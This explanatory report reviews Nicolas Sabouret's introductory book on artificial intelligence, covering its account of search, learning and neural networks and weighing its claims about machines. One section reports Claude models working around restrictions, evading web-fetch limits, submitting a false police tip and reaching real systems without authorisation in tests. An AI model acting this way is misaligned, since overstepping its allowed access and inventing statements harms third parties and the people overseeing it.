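# Nicolas Sabouret's "Comprendre l'intelligence artificielle" (2019): contents and reception

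## The author, the 2019 book and its definition of AI

Nicolas Sabouret's *Comprendre l'intelligence artificielle* ("understanding artificial intelligence", 2019) is an illustrated introduction to artificial intelligence (AI) for people who have never studied computing. Sabouret, a French computer scientist, explains the main methods behind AI programs and uses them to argue what such programs can and cannot do. An English translation followed in 2020. A second French edition, published in 2025, adds generative AI (programs such as ChatGPT that produce text, images or other content).

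Sabouret is a professor at Université Paris-Saclay. In *Nicolas Sabouret* (2021), a portrait in the university's series on its researchers, he recalls that he liked flying and had begun to prepare for the national civil aviation examination. Then a university class on types of programming languages persuaded him that computing was "a real science". His doctoral work dealt with multi-agent systems, in which many partly independent programs interact, and he wanted a person to be able to ask a running program to explain what it was doing. He became an associate professor in Paris in 2003 and a full professor in 2012.

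From about 2006 he also worked on affective computing, the use of computers to simulate, interpret and reproduce emotions and social behavior. He led the European project TARDIS (2010 to 2013), which built a simulated interview with a virtual character. With the electricity company EDF he worked on SMACH, a simulation of households' daily activities and the energy they use. On his research page, *Nicolas Sabouret*, he describes his field as the computer simulation of human behavior. He insists in print that computers only do as they are told, which fits his work on expressive virtual characters, since a virtual recruiter's reactions come from rules that a person has written.

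The attention that followed AlphaGo's 2016 victory over the South Korean Go champion Lee Sedol drew Sabouret into public debate. AlphaGo is a program from Google's company DeepMind. In the introduction to the second edition, which Ellipses published in 2025, Sabouret writes that his aim in 2019 was to demystify people's relationship with AI, and he asks whether anyone is surprised when a car beats Usain Bolt over 100 meters. The comparison is limited, since anybody can see why a car is faster, whereas AlphaGo played a move that, as Sabouret himself says, no human player had anticipated. Readers need an explanation of the program to see the two cases as alike, and he sets out to provide one.

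### The French debate and Luc Julia

Like Sabouret, de Ganay and Gillot wanted AI demystified, and they put the word in the title of their parliamentary report, *Pour une intelligence artificielle maîtrisée, utile et démystifiée* (2017), two years before his book. In 2018, the mathematician and member of parliament Cédric Villani wrote a national strategy report for the prime minister (Villani, 2018). President Emmanuel Macron gave a speech on AI the day after its release. In *Un bref aperçu du rapport Villani 2018*, Besse, Garivier and colleagues list the worries of the time as privacy, opaque decisions, lost jobs and lost sovereignty, alongside hopes for health care and transport.

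The most similar book on sale was Luc Julia and Ondine Khayat's *L'intelligence artificielle n'existe pas* (2019), "artificial intelligence does not exist". According to ActuIA's *Luc Julia*, the book came out in January 2019, and Julia co-designed the voice assistant Siri and was a vice-president at Samsung. The agency that handles the book's foreign rights puts French sales at more than 10,000 copies.

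Julia objects to the term "artificial intelligence". In the English version, Julia and Khayat's *There Is No Such Thing as Artificial Intelligence*, he traces the problem to the Dartmouth conference of 1956, where the term, coined by the computer scientist John McCarthy, caught on. He thinks it described what researchers wished computers could do rather than what they could do. He would keep the initials but have them stand for "augmented intelligence". He then discusses famous cases, including AlphaGo and the chess computer Deep Blue, and concludes each time that the machine carried out the task its programmers had given it.

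On that last point Sabouret agrees with him almost entirely. Both men want to calm the reader by pointing to the human being behind the program. But Julia's book is partly a memoir of his career in California and partly a forecast of daily life, while Sabouret's is closer to a short course. Sabouret also keeps the name "artificial intelligence". Julia's publisher, in its text for his book, blamed that term for "un immense malentendu" (an immense misunderstanding), and Sabouret uses the same phrase in his second edition about the term "machine learning".

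Fabien Richert (2019) criticises this kind of reassurance in *Du fétichisme des sémiomarchandises « parlantes » à l'asservissement machinique*, a Marxian study of voice assistants. He objects that Julia reduces every problem to a moral question of good and bad uses by individuals who are supposedly in full control, which leaves out the economic interests that shape the systems. The objection also applies to Sabouret, whose second introduction calls AI a tool that people must learn to master and protect from misuse.

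### Editions, readers and plan

The first edition has 196 pages. CRC Press published the English edition, *Understanding Artificial Intelligence*, in December 2020; it has 160 pages as an e-book. The second edition, *Comprendre l'intelligence artificielle et les IA génératives*, appeared on 18 November 2025 and has 240 pages. All three editions are intended for adults and teenagers without specialist knowledge. Lizete De Assis, who illustrated the first edition, is an artist and computer scientist, and has a master's degree in AI according to the publisher's notes to *Understanding Artificial Intelligence*.

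*Understanding Artificial Intelligence*, the English edition, has seventeen chapters in the e-book on Perlego, each with a subtitle describing what the reader will come to understand. The chapters fall into four groups.

| Chapters | Titles | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | What is Artificial Intelligence?; The Turing Test; Why Is It So Difficult? | Computers, algorithms and AI programs; the difficulty of measuring a computer's intelligence; limits on what a machine can calculate |
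| 4–8 | Lost in the Woods; Winning at Chess; The Journey Continues; Darwin 2.0; Small but Strong | Ways of searching for a solution |
| 9–14 | A Bit of Tidying Up; Taking an AI by the Hand; Learning to Count; Learning to Read; Learning as You Draw; Winning at Go | Machine learning, from classification to neural networks and reinforcement learning |
| 15–17 | Strong AI; Is There Cause for Concern?; To Infinity and Beyond! | Limits, misuse and prospects |

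### From column addition to the computer

In both the English edition and the second French edition, Sabouret begins chapter 1 with a primary-school sum, 346 + 78. The pupil writes the numbers in columns, adds the units (6 + 8 = 14), writes 4 and carries 1. The tens make 4 + 7 + 1 = 12, so the pupil writes 2 and carries 1 again, which brings the hundreds to 4 and the answer to 424. This method is an algorithm, a step-by-step procedure for processing information, and Sabouret compares it to an omelet recipe: crack the eggs, mix, pour into the pan. Anyone who follows the steps gets the result, even without knowing why they work.

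A pocket calculator has the same recipe wired into it. It accepts any two numbers, but its method is fixed. Sabouret then asks the reader to imagine writing the recipe in symbols that a machine can decode, and building a machine that takes in two numbers and a recipe. The same machine could then add or multiply, depending on the recipe it is given. A recipe, or algorithm, written in a language the machine can interpret is a program. Sabouret says the founding idea of computing is that an algorithm is itself a piece of information. He credits this idea to the English inventor Charles Babbage (1791–1871), whose programmable machine was never built, as Julia and Khayat point out.

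Writing a program for addition takes more care than the method taught in school suggests. In Sabouret's sketch, which he offers only as a rough idea, the computer takes the last digit of each number, adds them, writes the last digit of the sum in the "sum" cell and the rest in the "carry" cell, then repeats the process one column to the left. No step tells it to add the carry back in, so a computer that followed the steps exactly would give the wrong answer, 314, which illustrates his point about precision.

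Sabouret explains how computers work in general using an imaginary machine with a long tape, which the British mathematician Alan Turing described in 1936. He likens the tape to a reel of film with one symbol in each frame. The machine reads one cell at a time and follows numbered instructions. In his example, instruction 1267, if the cell holds a 0, the machine moves one cell to the right and goes to instruction 3146. If the cell holds a 1, the machine writes 0, moves one cell to the left and repeats instruction 1267. If it starts at the right-hand end of a row of 1s, it changes each 1 to 0 until it reaches a cell that already held a 0, then moves one cell back to the right and goes to instruction 3146.

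The format resembles a choose-your-own-adventure book, in which the reader notes that he has picked up a sword and turns to page 37. Sabouret points out that the reader chooses whether to open the chest or enter the dragon's lair, whereas the machine has no choices to make because the symbol in the cell and the instruction number determine every move.

Sabouret simplifies Turing's result when he writes in the second edition that Turing "a démontré" (demonstrated, or proved) that these machines can reproduce any algorithm, however complicated; the English edition has "showed". Turing proved that one such machine, the universal machine, can imitate any other if its tape carries a description of that other machine. That Turing machines can reproduce every possible algorithm is a separate claim, the Church–Turing thesis, also named after the American logician Alonzo Church. It is not a theorem,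 because "algorithm" in the everyday sense of a recipe has no mathematical definition. Logicians accept the thesis because their various attempts to define step-by-step calculation, including Church's, have all turned out to be equivalent. The simplification does little harm in a first book for teenagers, since the universal machine is enough for what Sabouret needs next.

### Programs that write programs

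In the second edition, Sabouret first explains machine learning using only the idea that if a program is data, another program can change or produce it. Writing every instruction for an AI program by hand is hard, so programmers write a program that uses data to build a second program, which then performs the task.

He returns to the adventure book to show what can go wrong. Suppose its author tells readers to rewrite the current page or add new instructions on the blank pages at the end. If they have to replace every "e" with a "w", nobody will be able to continue the story. If they have to look up the first letter of the first object they picked up, the outcome depends on the object. A learning program likewise needs people to give it sound instructions and well-chosen data.

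Sabouret uses AlphaGo as his worked example. Google's engineers wrote a program that studied games of Go and produced another program, which picked the best move in each position. Julia and Khayat report that the training used 30 million moves from 160,000 games, after which two copies of the program played each other to improve the result. Sabouret does not mention that second stage in chapter 1. He stresses that the work took years and that the resulting program plays only Go. To get a program that plays chess, computer scientists would have to adapt the first program.

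"A program that writes programs" helps demystify the word "learning", but it could mislead a reader into picturing the machine composing lists of instructions like the one for addition. Usually the first program only adjusts numbers inside a formula whose form the programmers chose. Julia and Khayat give a toy example in which one sensor counts paws and another detects scales. The programmer feeds in correctly labeled examples of dogs and snakes, and the learning program sets the weight of each measurement until the formula separates the two kinds. The finished formula is the second program in Sabouret's phrase. It will probably recognize a new dog, but it will rate a crocodile, which has both paws and scales, as about equally likely to be a dog or a snake.

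### Minsky's definition

Sabouret takes his definition of AI from Marvin Minsky, one of the American founders of the field; the English edition dates it to 1968. Minsky defines AI as the building of programs for tasks that humans "for the moment" perform more satisfactorily, because the tasks call for high-level mental processes such as perceptual learning, the organization of memory and critical reasoning. Sabouret draws two conclusions. First, the programs need not do these tasks as people would, and many of the methods in the book look nothing like human thought. Second, since AI consists of writing programs, one ought to say "an AI program" and not "an AI". The shorter phrase suggests a being of some kind and obscures the fact that somebody wrote the program. A few lines later, however, Sabouret himself refers to what "an AI" does, and the English title of chapter 10 is "Taking an AI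 by the Hand".

In the second edition he calls Minsky's definition "assez frustrante", rather frustrating. Because of the phrase "for the moment", a task stops counting as AI as soon as a machine does it as well as a person. His example is satellite navigation. People no longer marvel that a GPS can find the way to Grandma's house in the Cantal, in rural central France, but he insists that it is AI. His own list of things AI programs can do has the same difficulty. It includes playing chess well, but Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, so on a strict reading of Minsky's definition, chess had stopped counting as AI long before Sabouret wrote.

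Villani ran into the same problem while preparing his 2018 report. In an interview for *Regards*' *L'IA rend fou* (2026), he recalls settling for a "pseudo-definition" of AI as any electronic technique that automates a task one would have thought reserved for humans. He has since added that it must also attract "le buzz", because what people call AI in one period sometimes loses the label in another. Villani accepts that the boundary moves and treats AI as a social and political label as much as a technical one, whereas Sabouret wants the GPS to keep counting as AI.

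Sabouret considers an alternative definition from the January 1979 issue of the magazine *La Recherche*, which described AI as the search for ways to give computer systems intellectual capacities comparable to those of human beings. Under that definition, the range of things counted as AI would not shrink with every success, but he rejects it as a return to fantasy. He argues that programmers do not give machines intellectual capacities but let them do by calculation things that people do with their intelligence. Taken literally, his own description is too broad, because a child needs intelligence to add 346 and 78, so a pocket calculator would count as AI. In practice, Sabouret identifies AI by its methods. He includes the GPS because it runs on algorithms that came out of AI research. At the end of chapter 1, he says that understanding what AI is requires looking at the methods one by one.

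## How the book explains search, learning and the history of AI

Sabouret covers those methods in chapters 3 to 14. This report's account of them is based on the English edition's section headings, as listed in the University of Pennsylvania's library catalogue, and on the publisher's keywords in the bookseller Lavoisier's listing. The explanations of the methods given here are standard ones, and Sabouret's own may differ in detail.

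Sabouret covers search and optimization before learning. Chapters 3 to 8 (pages 23 to 76), which begin with the limits of calculation and move on to search and optimization, get nearly as much space as the six chapters on machine learning (pages 77 to 136). In *L'intelligence artificielle en pratique avec Python*, Bersini and Hasselmann (2023) also treat search, optimization and learning as the fundamentals of the field, and say that people often confuse them. Another French book, *L'intelligence artificielle*, covers most of the same methods but adds fuzzy logic and expert systems, which are programs that apply specialists' rules. Sabouret's book has no heading for either topic, although expert systems were the main commercial form of AI in the 1980s.

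### Counting the steps

Chapter 3 is about limits on what a machine can calculate. Some limits are absolute. For example, Turing proved in 1936 that no program can tell, for every program and input, whether that program will ever stop. The sections headed "Counting Operations" and "This Is Getting Complex" are about a more everyday limit, the time a calculation takes.

A computer can easily add two 100-digit numbers, which takes only about ten times as many steps as adding two 10-digit numbers. But trying every selection from a pile of weights to see whether any adds up to exactly one kilogram takes 1,024 attempts for 10 weights and more than a billion for 30, because each extra weight doubles the number. A computer twice as fast can handle only one more weight in the same time. Most of the methods in the book's next five chapters avoid trying every possibility.

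### Finding a route and choosing a move

In chapter 4, "Lost in the Woods", Sabouret starts with a walk in Paris and how a GPS works. A route-finding program treats the map as a graph, in which the junctions are points, the streets are links between them, and each link has a length. Dijkstra's algorithm, which the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra published in 1959, works outward from the start. At each step it takes the unvisited junction nearest to the start and checks whether going through it shortens the way to the neighboring ones. When it reaches the destination, it has found the shortest route.

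On a big map this is slow, since the search spreads in every direction. The heading "A Head in the Stars" is probably a pun on A* (pronounced "A star"), an algorithm that also estimates how far each junction is from the destination. "Follow the Crows" presumably refers to the usual estimate, the distance as the crow flies. With it, a program planning a route from Paris to Grandma's house in the Cantal spends little time on the roads to Lille.

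The estimate is a heuristic, a rule of thumb for finding a good answer quickly, usually with no guarantee that it is the best one. With straight-line distance as the estimate, however, A* still finds the shortest route, because no road can be shorter than a straight line. If the estimate were sometimes too long, A* could miss that route.

Route planners cannot use Dijkstra's algorithm or A* unmodified, according to Hackaday's *Where Graph Theory Meets The Road* (2024). *From Labyrinths to Leapfrogs* describes a faster method, which divides the city into clusters of junctions, picks a hub in each, plans a path from hub to hub and then fills in the local streets. In tests on the transport networks of Paris, Prague and Dubai, this method was 10 to 50 times faster than Dijkstra's algorithm, but its routes were slightly longer on average than the shortest ones. Sabouret's heading for this kind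 of trade-off is "The Best Is the Enemy of the Good".

Search also needs a well-defined problem. According to *State Spaces*, a textbook section, the program needs a description of every possible situation, the current situation, the effect of each action, and a way to recognize the goal. *Search and problem solving*, part of the Elements of AI online course for beginners, emphasizes the stage before the search, when someone has to define the choices and the goal, and warns that this is often far from trivial. That supports Sabouret's claim in chapter 1 that any intelligence in the program comes from the programmer.

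Chess, the subject of chapter 5, adds an opponent. Lea, in *Computer chess*, classes it as a game without chance and with perfect information, meaning that both players see the whole board. Programs can play such games using minimax, a method that goes back to a theorem the mathematician John von Neumann proved in 1928. The program assumes that the opponent will always choose the reply that is worst for the program. Suppose move A would leave the program either 3 points ahead or 5 behind, depending on the reply, while move B would leave it either 1 point ahead or level. The program plays B, because its worst outcome is a level position.

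Minimax would play perfect chess if it could search every line to the end of the game. But Karatekin (2026), in *Modern Chess AI Development*, cites the usual estimate of about 10^120 possible games, far too many to list. So the program stops after a certain number of moves and scores the position with a heuristic, for instance by counting 1 point for a pawn and 9 for a queen. A good heuristic is hard to write. One that only counts pieces will rate a player who has just sacrificed a queen to force checkmate as losing badly.

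Sabouret ends the chapter with "A Disappointing Victory", which presumably refers to Deep Blue's chess victory in 1997. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, which disappointed people who had expected a chess champion to need something like human thought. Machines now play much better than any person, and Anicker (2025), in *When machines take over*, argues that they have also changed the meaning and power structures of professional chess.

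### The traveling salesman

Chapter 6 is about a traveler who must visit several towns and return home by the shortest route. The following example is this report's own, not Sabouret's.

Ten towns can be visited in 3,628,800 different orders. Many of these are the same round trip because, as EPFL's *Notes de cours* explain, the starting point and direction make no difference. Each trip is counted 20 times, once for each of ten starting points in each of two directions, so there are 181,440 different round trips, which a computer can check in a moment. With 20 towns there are about 6 × 10^16, and a computer that checked a billion a second would need nearly two years.

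Cleverer exact methods solve the problem for 20 towns in seconds, but the computer scientist Thibaut Lust writes that even the best exact algorithm takes a time that grows exponentially with the number of towns. His claim assumes that P ≠ NP, a conjecture about hard problems that most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved.

The nearest-town heuristic avoids this by always going to the closest town not yet visited. For 20 towns, it compares only 190 distances. It is a greedy algorithm, meaning it takes whatever looks best at each step and never revises a choice.

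The heuristic can miss the shortest route, as an example with four towns on a straight road shows. The traveler lives in one of them, and the others are 1 km east, 5 km east and 2 km west. Following the heuristic, the traveler goes first to the town 1 km east. From there the western town is 3 km away and the far eastern one 4 km, so the traveler turns back west, then drives 7 km to the far eastern town and 5 km home, for a total of 16 km. The trip would have been 14 km if the traveler had continued to the far eastern town before turning back.

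A program can often improve such a trip afterward. Swapping the last two towns in this one shortens it from 16 km to 14. The chapter's subtitle, "Understanding That One Graph Can Conceal Another", probably refers to a second graph, in which each point is a complete trip and each link is a small change, such as a swap. The program can explore this graph as it would a map. It may get stuck at a trip that no single swap improves, even though a much better one exists. Tabu search, one of the publisher's keywords, deals with this by keeping a list of recent trips or changes that the program may not go back to, so it has to accept a worse trip for a while and look further.

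### Herds and ants

Chapter 7 covers evolutionary algorithms, which explore the same space with many candidate solutions at once. The program starts with a random collection of trips, keeps the shorter ones and combines them in pairs. A "child" might take a run of towns from one parent and visit the rest in the other parent's order. The program repeats this process for many generations, occasionally making a random change so that the trips don't all become alike. The method doesn't guarantee the best trip, and the chapter's last heading is "This Doesn't Solve Everything, However".

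In chapter 8, Sabouret introduces multi-agent systems through ants. Real ants lay pheromone trails that other ants tend to follow. Each artificial ant builds a whole trip, choosing each link partly at random but favoring links with more simulated pheromone. Shorter trips earn their links a larger deposit, so more ants take those links and strengthen them further. The colony usually settles on a short trip this way, although no ant compares complete trips. Montana State University's *From Real to Artificial Ants* lists the decay of the trails among the main ingredients and stresses getting its rate right. If the trails faded too slowly, a mediocre early trip could attract the whole colony.

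### Sorting and learning from examples

The chapters on learning begin with chapter 9, "A Bit of Tidying Up", in which a program receives unlabeled items and has to group similar ones together. The headings "It's All a Matter of Distance" and "Starting Over Again and Again" fit the best-known method, k-means clustering. The programmer chooses the number of groups, and the program picks a starting center for each. It assigns every item to the nearest center, moves each center to the average of its group and repeats both steps until nothing changes. The result depends on which measurements the programmer has supplied, which fits another heading, "There Is No Right Solution". For example, a dolphin belongs with a lion if the program compares weight, but with a shark if it compares habitat.

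Chapter 10 is about supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples that come with the right answer. The program looks for a rule that reproduces those answers and can be applied to new cases. One form of rule is a decision tree, a series of questions in which each answer determines the next. The heading "Trees Again" in chapter 11 suggests that Sabouret uses decision trees.

Chapter 11 covers statistical learning, in which the examples become points in a space and the program looks for a boundary between two classes. Many lines may separate the cats from the dogs in the examples. A support vector machine picks the one with the widest gap on either side, so that a new animal slightly different from the old ones should still fall on the correct side. Sometimes no straight line can separate the classes, for instance when one forms a ring around the other. If the program adds each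 point's distance from the middle as an extra measurement, a flat plane can separate the ring from its center. Sabouret also introduces kernels, mathematical shortcuts that give the benefit of such extra measurements without computing each one.

### Neural networks

Chapter 12 opens with "Draw Me a Neuron". An artificial neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a number, its weight, adds up the results and adds one more number, the bias. If the total is above zero it outputs "yes", otherwise "no". Here is another example of this reference's own, with inputs of 1 and 1, weights of 0.2 and 0.3 and a bias of −0.6:

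(1 × 0.2) + (1 × 0.3) − 0.6 = −0.1, so the output is "no".

Suppose the right answer was "yes". The learning program adds 0.1 to both weights and to the bias, which become 0.3, 0.4 and −0.5:

(1 × 0.3) + (1 × 0.4) − 0.5 = 0.2, so the output is now "yes".

If one input had been 0, the program would have left its weight unchanged, because that input didn't contribute to the mistake. After a wrong "yes", the program subtracts instead of adding. Correcting one example can make the program wrong on another, so it has to go through the whole set repeatedly. Sabouret calls one section "A Long Learning Process". He describes the learning program as having written a new program just by changing three numbers.

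A single neuron cannot learn every rule. For example, it cannot learn to answer "yes" if exactly one of its two inputs is 1 and "no" otherwise. For the inputs 0 and 0 to give "no", the bias must be zero or negative. Each weight must then be large enough to outweigh the bias by itself, so the two weights together also outweigh it, and the inputs 1 and 1 wrongly give "yes". The remedy, under the heading "One More Layer!", is to have some neurons feed their outputs to others. The learning program must then calculate backward from the output to find how much each inner weight contributed to the final error.

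In *How AI Works*, Kneusel (2023) calls the relationship between artificial and biological neurons superficial because they operate in entirely different ways. Sabouret probably makes the same point with his heading "Where Did My Brain Go?", which would fit his insistence that AI methods need not resemble human thought.

Deep learning, the subject of chapter 13, uses networks with many layers. In a network trained on photographs, the early layers typically respond to edges and later ones to shapes and whole objects, although no programmer has defined these features. Such networks need an enormous number of multiplications. Graphics cards, which manufacturers developed for video games, do thousands of these at the same time. They link the chapter's two opening topics, "Are Video Games Bad for Your Health?" and "Parallel Computing".

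Chapter 14, "Winning at Go", covers reinforcement learning, in which a program learns without being told the right moves. It tries moves, finds out at the end whether it has won, and makes the choices that led to wins more likely next time. It must also keep trying moves that look worse, because a gambler who stays with the first slot machine that pays out will never learn that the next one pays better. Sabouret names one section after roulette bets and the next "No Need to Be Stubborn".

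AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo, started with only the rules and studied no human games. Hassabis reports in *Far from being just a game* that in 2017 it beat the best chess program of the time after only a few hours of training. AlphaZero still looks ahead through possible moves, but a neural network replaces the handwritten heuristic of chapter 5 for scoring positions. The leading conventional chess programs have since adopted neural networks to score positions too. The book's chapters on search are therefore still useful to a reader in 2026, because the strongest game-playing programs combine search with learning.

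### History through people and programs

In the English edition, the section "A Short History of AI" comes only on page 41, at the start of the chess chapter, and takes up about three pages. Sabouret tells the rest of the history through the person or program behind each idea: Babbage and Turing in chapter 1, the first chatbots in chapter 2, von Neumann in chapter 5, and AlphaGo near the end. Perlego's table of contents lists "They Made AI" as the book's last item. Telling it this way suits his argument that people write the programs, though it can make the history look like a series of bright ideas. His discussion of graphics cards helps correct that impression, because neural networks were decades old when the hardware for deep learning arrived.

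Some ideas also have more than one source. Sabouret credits Babbage with the idea of treating an algorithm as information, but Babbage planned to feed instructions to his machine on punched cards and keep the numbers in a separate store. Programs and data did not share one memory until the designs of the 1940s, and sharing it makes it easy for one program to change another. *The Genesis of Modern Computing and AI* traces both that kind of computer and the neural network to a single 1943 paper by Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts.

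Sabouret gives most detail on ELIZA, which the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in 1966 and which the second edition calls the first chatbot. ELIZA scans what the user types for keywords and replies with a stock phrase on the matching topic, such as family, health or computers. If someone asks whether it has a mother, it matches the word "mother" to the family topic and replies with a question about whether the person would like to talk about their family. When it finds no keyword, it turns the user's words into a question. For example, if the user asks the color of Henri IV's white horse, an old French trick question, ELIZA responds by asking why the user wants to know the color of Henri IV's white horse. Weizenbaum's best-known version imitated a psychotherapist, from whom people expect questions rather than answers.

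Sabouret discusses ELIZA and then ALICE, a chatbot that Richard Wallace developed in the 1990s, in his chapter on the Turing test. In this test, a judge tries to tell a program from a person by their typed replies.

Two historical statements in that chapter of the second edition are wrong. Sabouret writes that William Stern invented the IQ test in the 1950s. Stern, a German psychologist who died in 1938, proposed the intelligence quotient in 1912, defining it as a child's mental age divided by their real age. Two Frenchmen, Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon, had already created the first practical intelligence test in 1905. Sabouret may have been thinking of the American psychologist David Wechsler, who published a widely used test for adults in 1955.

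He also writes that the Loebner Prize, a contest for chatbots that try to pass as human, became annual in 2006 because nobody had won the main award. The contest had already taken place every year since 1991, and ALICE won it in 2000, 2001 and 2004, though the main award did go unclaimed. The contest was last held in 2019, but Sabouret still describes it in the present tense in 2025.

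## What the book says AI can and cannot do

Sabouret makes four claims based on these methods: a machine only follows its algorithm, each problem needs its own program, machines calculate and do not think, and AI is a tool whose danger comes from misuse. He makes the first two in chapter 1 and gives his fullest reasons for the other two in interviews.

### Following the algorithm

In the English edition, Sabouret writes that computers "simply do what we ask of them, nothing more", and that any intelligence in an AI program comes from the programmer. In chapter 2 of the second edition, he applies this to IQ tests by asking whether a computer's score would measure the machine, the person who wrote the algorithm, or the quality of the data. He adds that somebody would first have to translate the questions into 0s and 1s. That difficulty had largely gone by 2025, because chatbots could take questions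 in ordinary language and pictures.

"What we ask of them" can mean the code we give computers or the result we intend. Every computer runs its code, from a pocket calculator to the largest model of 2026, but it may not do what its makers intended. If an addition program gives 314 instead of 424, a programmer can look through the steps and find the missing one. For a large neural network, programmers write only the learning procedure, which then sets billions of numbers. Nobody can reliably tell from those numbers what the program will do in a new situation.

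*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), by the American AI company Anthropic, gives examples involving its model Claude, which can operate websites and software by itself. In tests and internal use, Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and got around a restriction on data that required a token or a fee. It also used link-shortening services to evade limits in its tool for fetching web pages. The company says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026), it describes most of them as "persistence", meaning that Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping" when it cannot complete a task as given.

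In one case, a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was inventing and carrying out example tasks on random web pages when it came across a police page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and submitted a tip. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the instructions forbade logging in, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but did not forbid submitting forms. The tip ended up in the site's spam, and the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October, nearly three months later.

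Sabouret has a good answer to this case, because people wrote instructions with a gap in them. But in chapter 1 he expects bad instructions to produce a program full of errors that can't do anything "intelligent". The false tip, though, was fluent and on topic, and in the cases of persistence the program got around a restriction that was in place.

More serious incidents occurred in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but somebody had mistakenly connected the test to the real internet. Sabouret could fairly blame people for these incidents, but that would be harder with the one described in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*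 (2026). The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had deliberately left internet access on while Claude Mythos 5 tried to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test's intended scope in ways that affected real people and organizations.

The second half of the claim, that the intelligence is the programmer's, is hard to defend even for AlphaGo, Sabouret's favorite example. Its programmers deserve credit for the learning method, but they could not have found the move that surprised human players, and Lee Sedol would have beaten any of them at Go.

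### One program for each problem

Sabouret writes in the second edition that "chaque problème nécessite un programme spécifique et des données adaptées" (each problem needs a specific program and suitable data). He says there is no program that solves every problem and makes the coffee as well, and that nobody expects a racing car to beat eggs and do the laundry. To adapt AlphaGo's learning program to chess, computer scientists would have to describe the rules and explain how to analyze a chessboard.

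AlphaZero had already weakened this argument before the first edition came out. The program, described by Silver, Hubert, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2018) in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go through self-play*, used one learning method for chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. The researchers still had to supply each game's rules and a way of representing its board, and they trained a separate network for each game. The network trained on chess therefore could not play Go, as Sabouret would expect. But nobody had to specify how to judge a chess position, which had been the hard part of writing a chess program.

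The general-purpose models of 2026 are a bigger problem for Sabouret's argument, since one trained network can translate a letter, write a program and work through a mathematics problem. AlphaZero needed a separate network for each game. Specialized models remain useful in some fields, but a new task no longer always requires one.

Sabouret also says that computers will not soon write programs for problems they were not designed for. Language models now do this routinely, working from a user's description of the task in ordinary words. This contradicts the claim that each task needs its own program, but it supports Sabouret's view that such programs depend on people, because someone still has to describe the task and check the result.

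Sabouret might reply that a language model has one specific task, continuing a text, and that translations, proofs and computer code are all text. That fairly describes how these models begin their training. But if the "one problem" includes everything people can write, readers can no longer learn much from the rule about what AI cannot do.

The claim appears on page 16 of the second edition, which came out three years after ChatGPT. On page 4, Sabouret says ChatGPT can answer any question and talk about any subject in any language. He does not reconcile the two passages in chapter 1, and a teenager who has used ChatGPT for both history and mathematics homework will probably notice the inconsistency.

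Sabouret, a professor at Université Paris-Saclay, said something similar in a June 2023 interview with Altissia, a language-learning company. He said AI programs at the time were not capable of "general" intelligence, which he explained as adapting to very diverse tasks. He also agreed with Luc Julia's remark that intelligence includes knowing how to make a sandwich as well as winning at Go. By Sabouret's explanation, models that translate letters and write software have a good deal of general intelligence, though a language model without a robot still can't do physical tasks such as making a sandwich.

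General AI in this sense differs from strong AI, a machine with a mind like a human's. A program could handle every task a person can and still have no experiences, so progress since 2019 on the range of tasks AI can handle does not settle whether any machine has a mind. Chapter 15 of the English edition is titled "Strong AI" and subtitled "Understanding AI's Limitations".

### Calculating and thinking

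Sabouret said in the 2023 interview, "Machines calculate – they do not 'think'". He tells audiences that there is no intelligence in artificial intelligence, no learning in machine learning and no neurons in neural networks.

In chapter 2 of the second edition, Sabouret uses everyday examples to argue that human intelligence includes more than memory and arithmetic. An encyclopedia contains the year Moscow was founded, and a calculator multiplies 26,534 by 347 in an instant, but nobody calls either intelligent. When the baker says he has run out of flour, we understand that there will be no bread. Doctors draw on past cases to make a diagnosis, and people can retell a novel to friends in different words and still be understood. These were good examples in 2019, when programs did all of this poorly. A chatbot in 2026 can draw the conclusion about the flour and retell the novel, so the examples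 no longer distinguish people from machines, though Sabouret can still say that the chatbot does this by calculation.

The computer scientist Bruno Mermet pressed him on this in 2024. Mermet, in *L'intelligence artificielle n'est pas une question technologique*, reviewed the 2023 book that Sabouret wrote with the philosopher Laurent Bibard, and interviewed them both. He put an argument to them in three steps:

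1. Human intelligence comes from the working of the brain.
2. The brain is a set of connected neurons that work by electrochemical processes.
3. A computer can reproduce any electrochemical process.

Sabouret finds two faults in the argument that a computer can reproduce human intelligence. Against the first step, he says that emotions and the whole body take part in intelligence, though he is willing to accept the step for the sake of argument. His main objection is to the third step, because every operation in a simulation takes time, and reproducing all the brain's processes would take an astronomical amount of time. Bibard thinks the first step is the real mistake. When a student began a sentence with "My brain...", he replied that if he saw thirty brains on the tables in front of him, he would run away. He said that he teaches people, and that nobody has seen a human brain work outside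 a body.

The point about the body makes the simulation bigger but doesn't change the argument, because the body also runs on physical and chemical processes. The point about time is stronger, but it concerns what is practical. If speed is the only obstacle, a fast enough computer could reproduce human intelligence, so Sabouret has conceded that this is possible in principle. How fast it would need to be is uncertain, because nobody knows how much detail matters for intelligence. Tracking every molecule would be hopeless, but simulating only which neurons fire, and when, would take far less computing.

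Matching human abilities is a different aim from simulating a brain, and does not seem to require it. Sabouret's own book supports this. Following Minsky's definition, he stresses that AI programs need not do a task as people do it, and he compares AlphaGo to a car, which outruns a sprinter without copying his legs. In his reply to Mermet, he therefore rules out one slow way to build a thinking machine but says little about what other programs might do.

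In the same conversation, Mermet read out ChatGPT's summary of the 2023 book. He had given it only the title and a line or two about each author. The summary listed topics such as the definition of intelligence, the effect on work, and governance. Sabouret said it didn't match the book at all, and took this as further proof that a machine is confined to the past while people can go beyond the given framework. A human critic with the same information would probably have guessed much the same topics, so this was a poor test of that difference.

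### The Turing test

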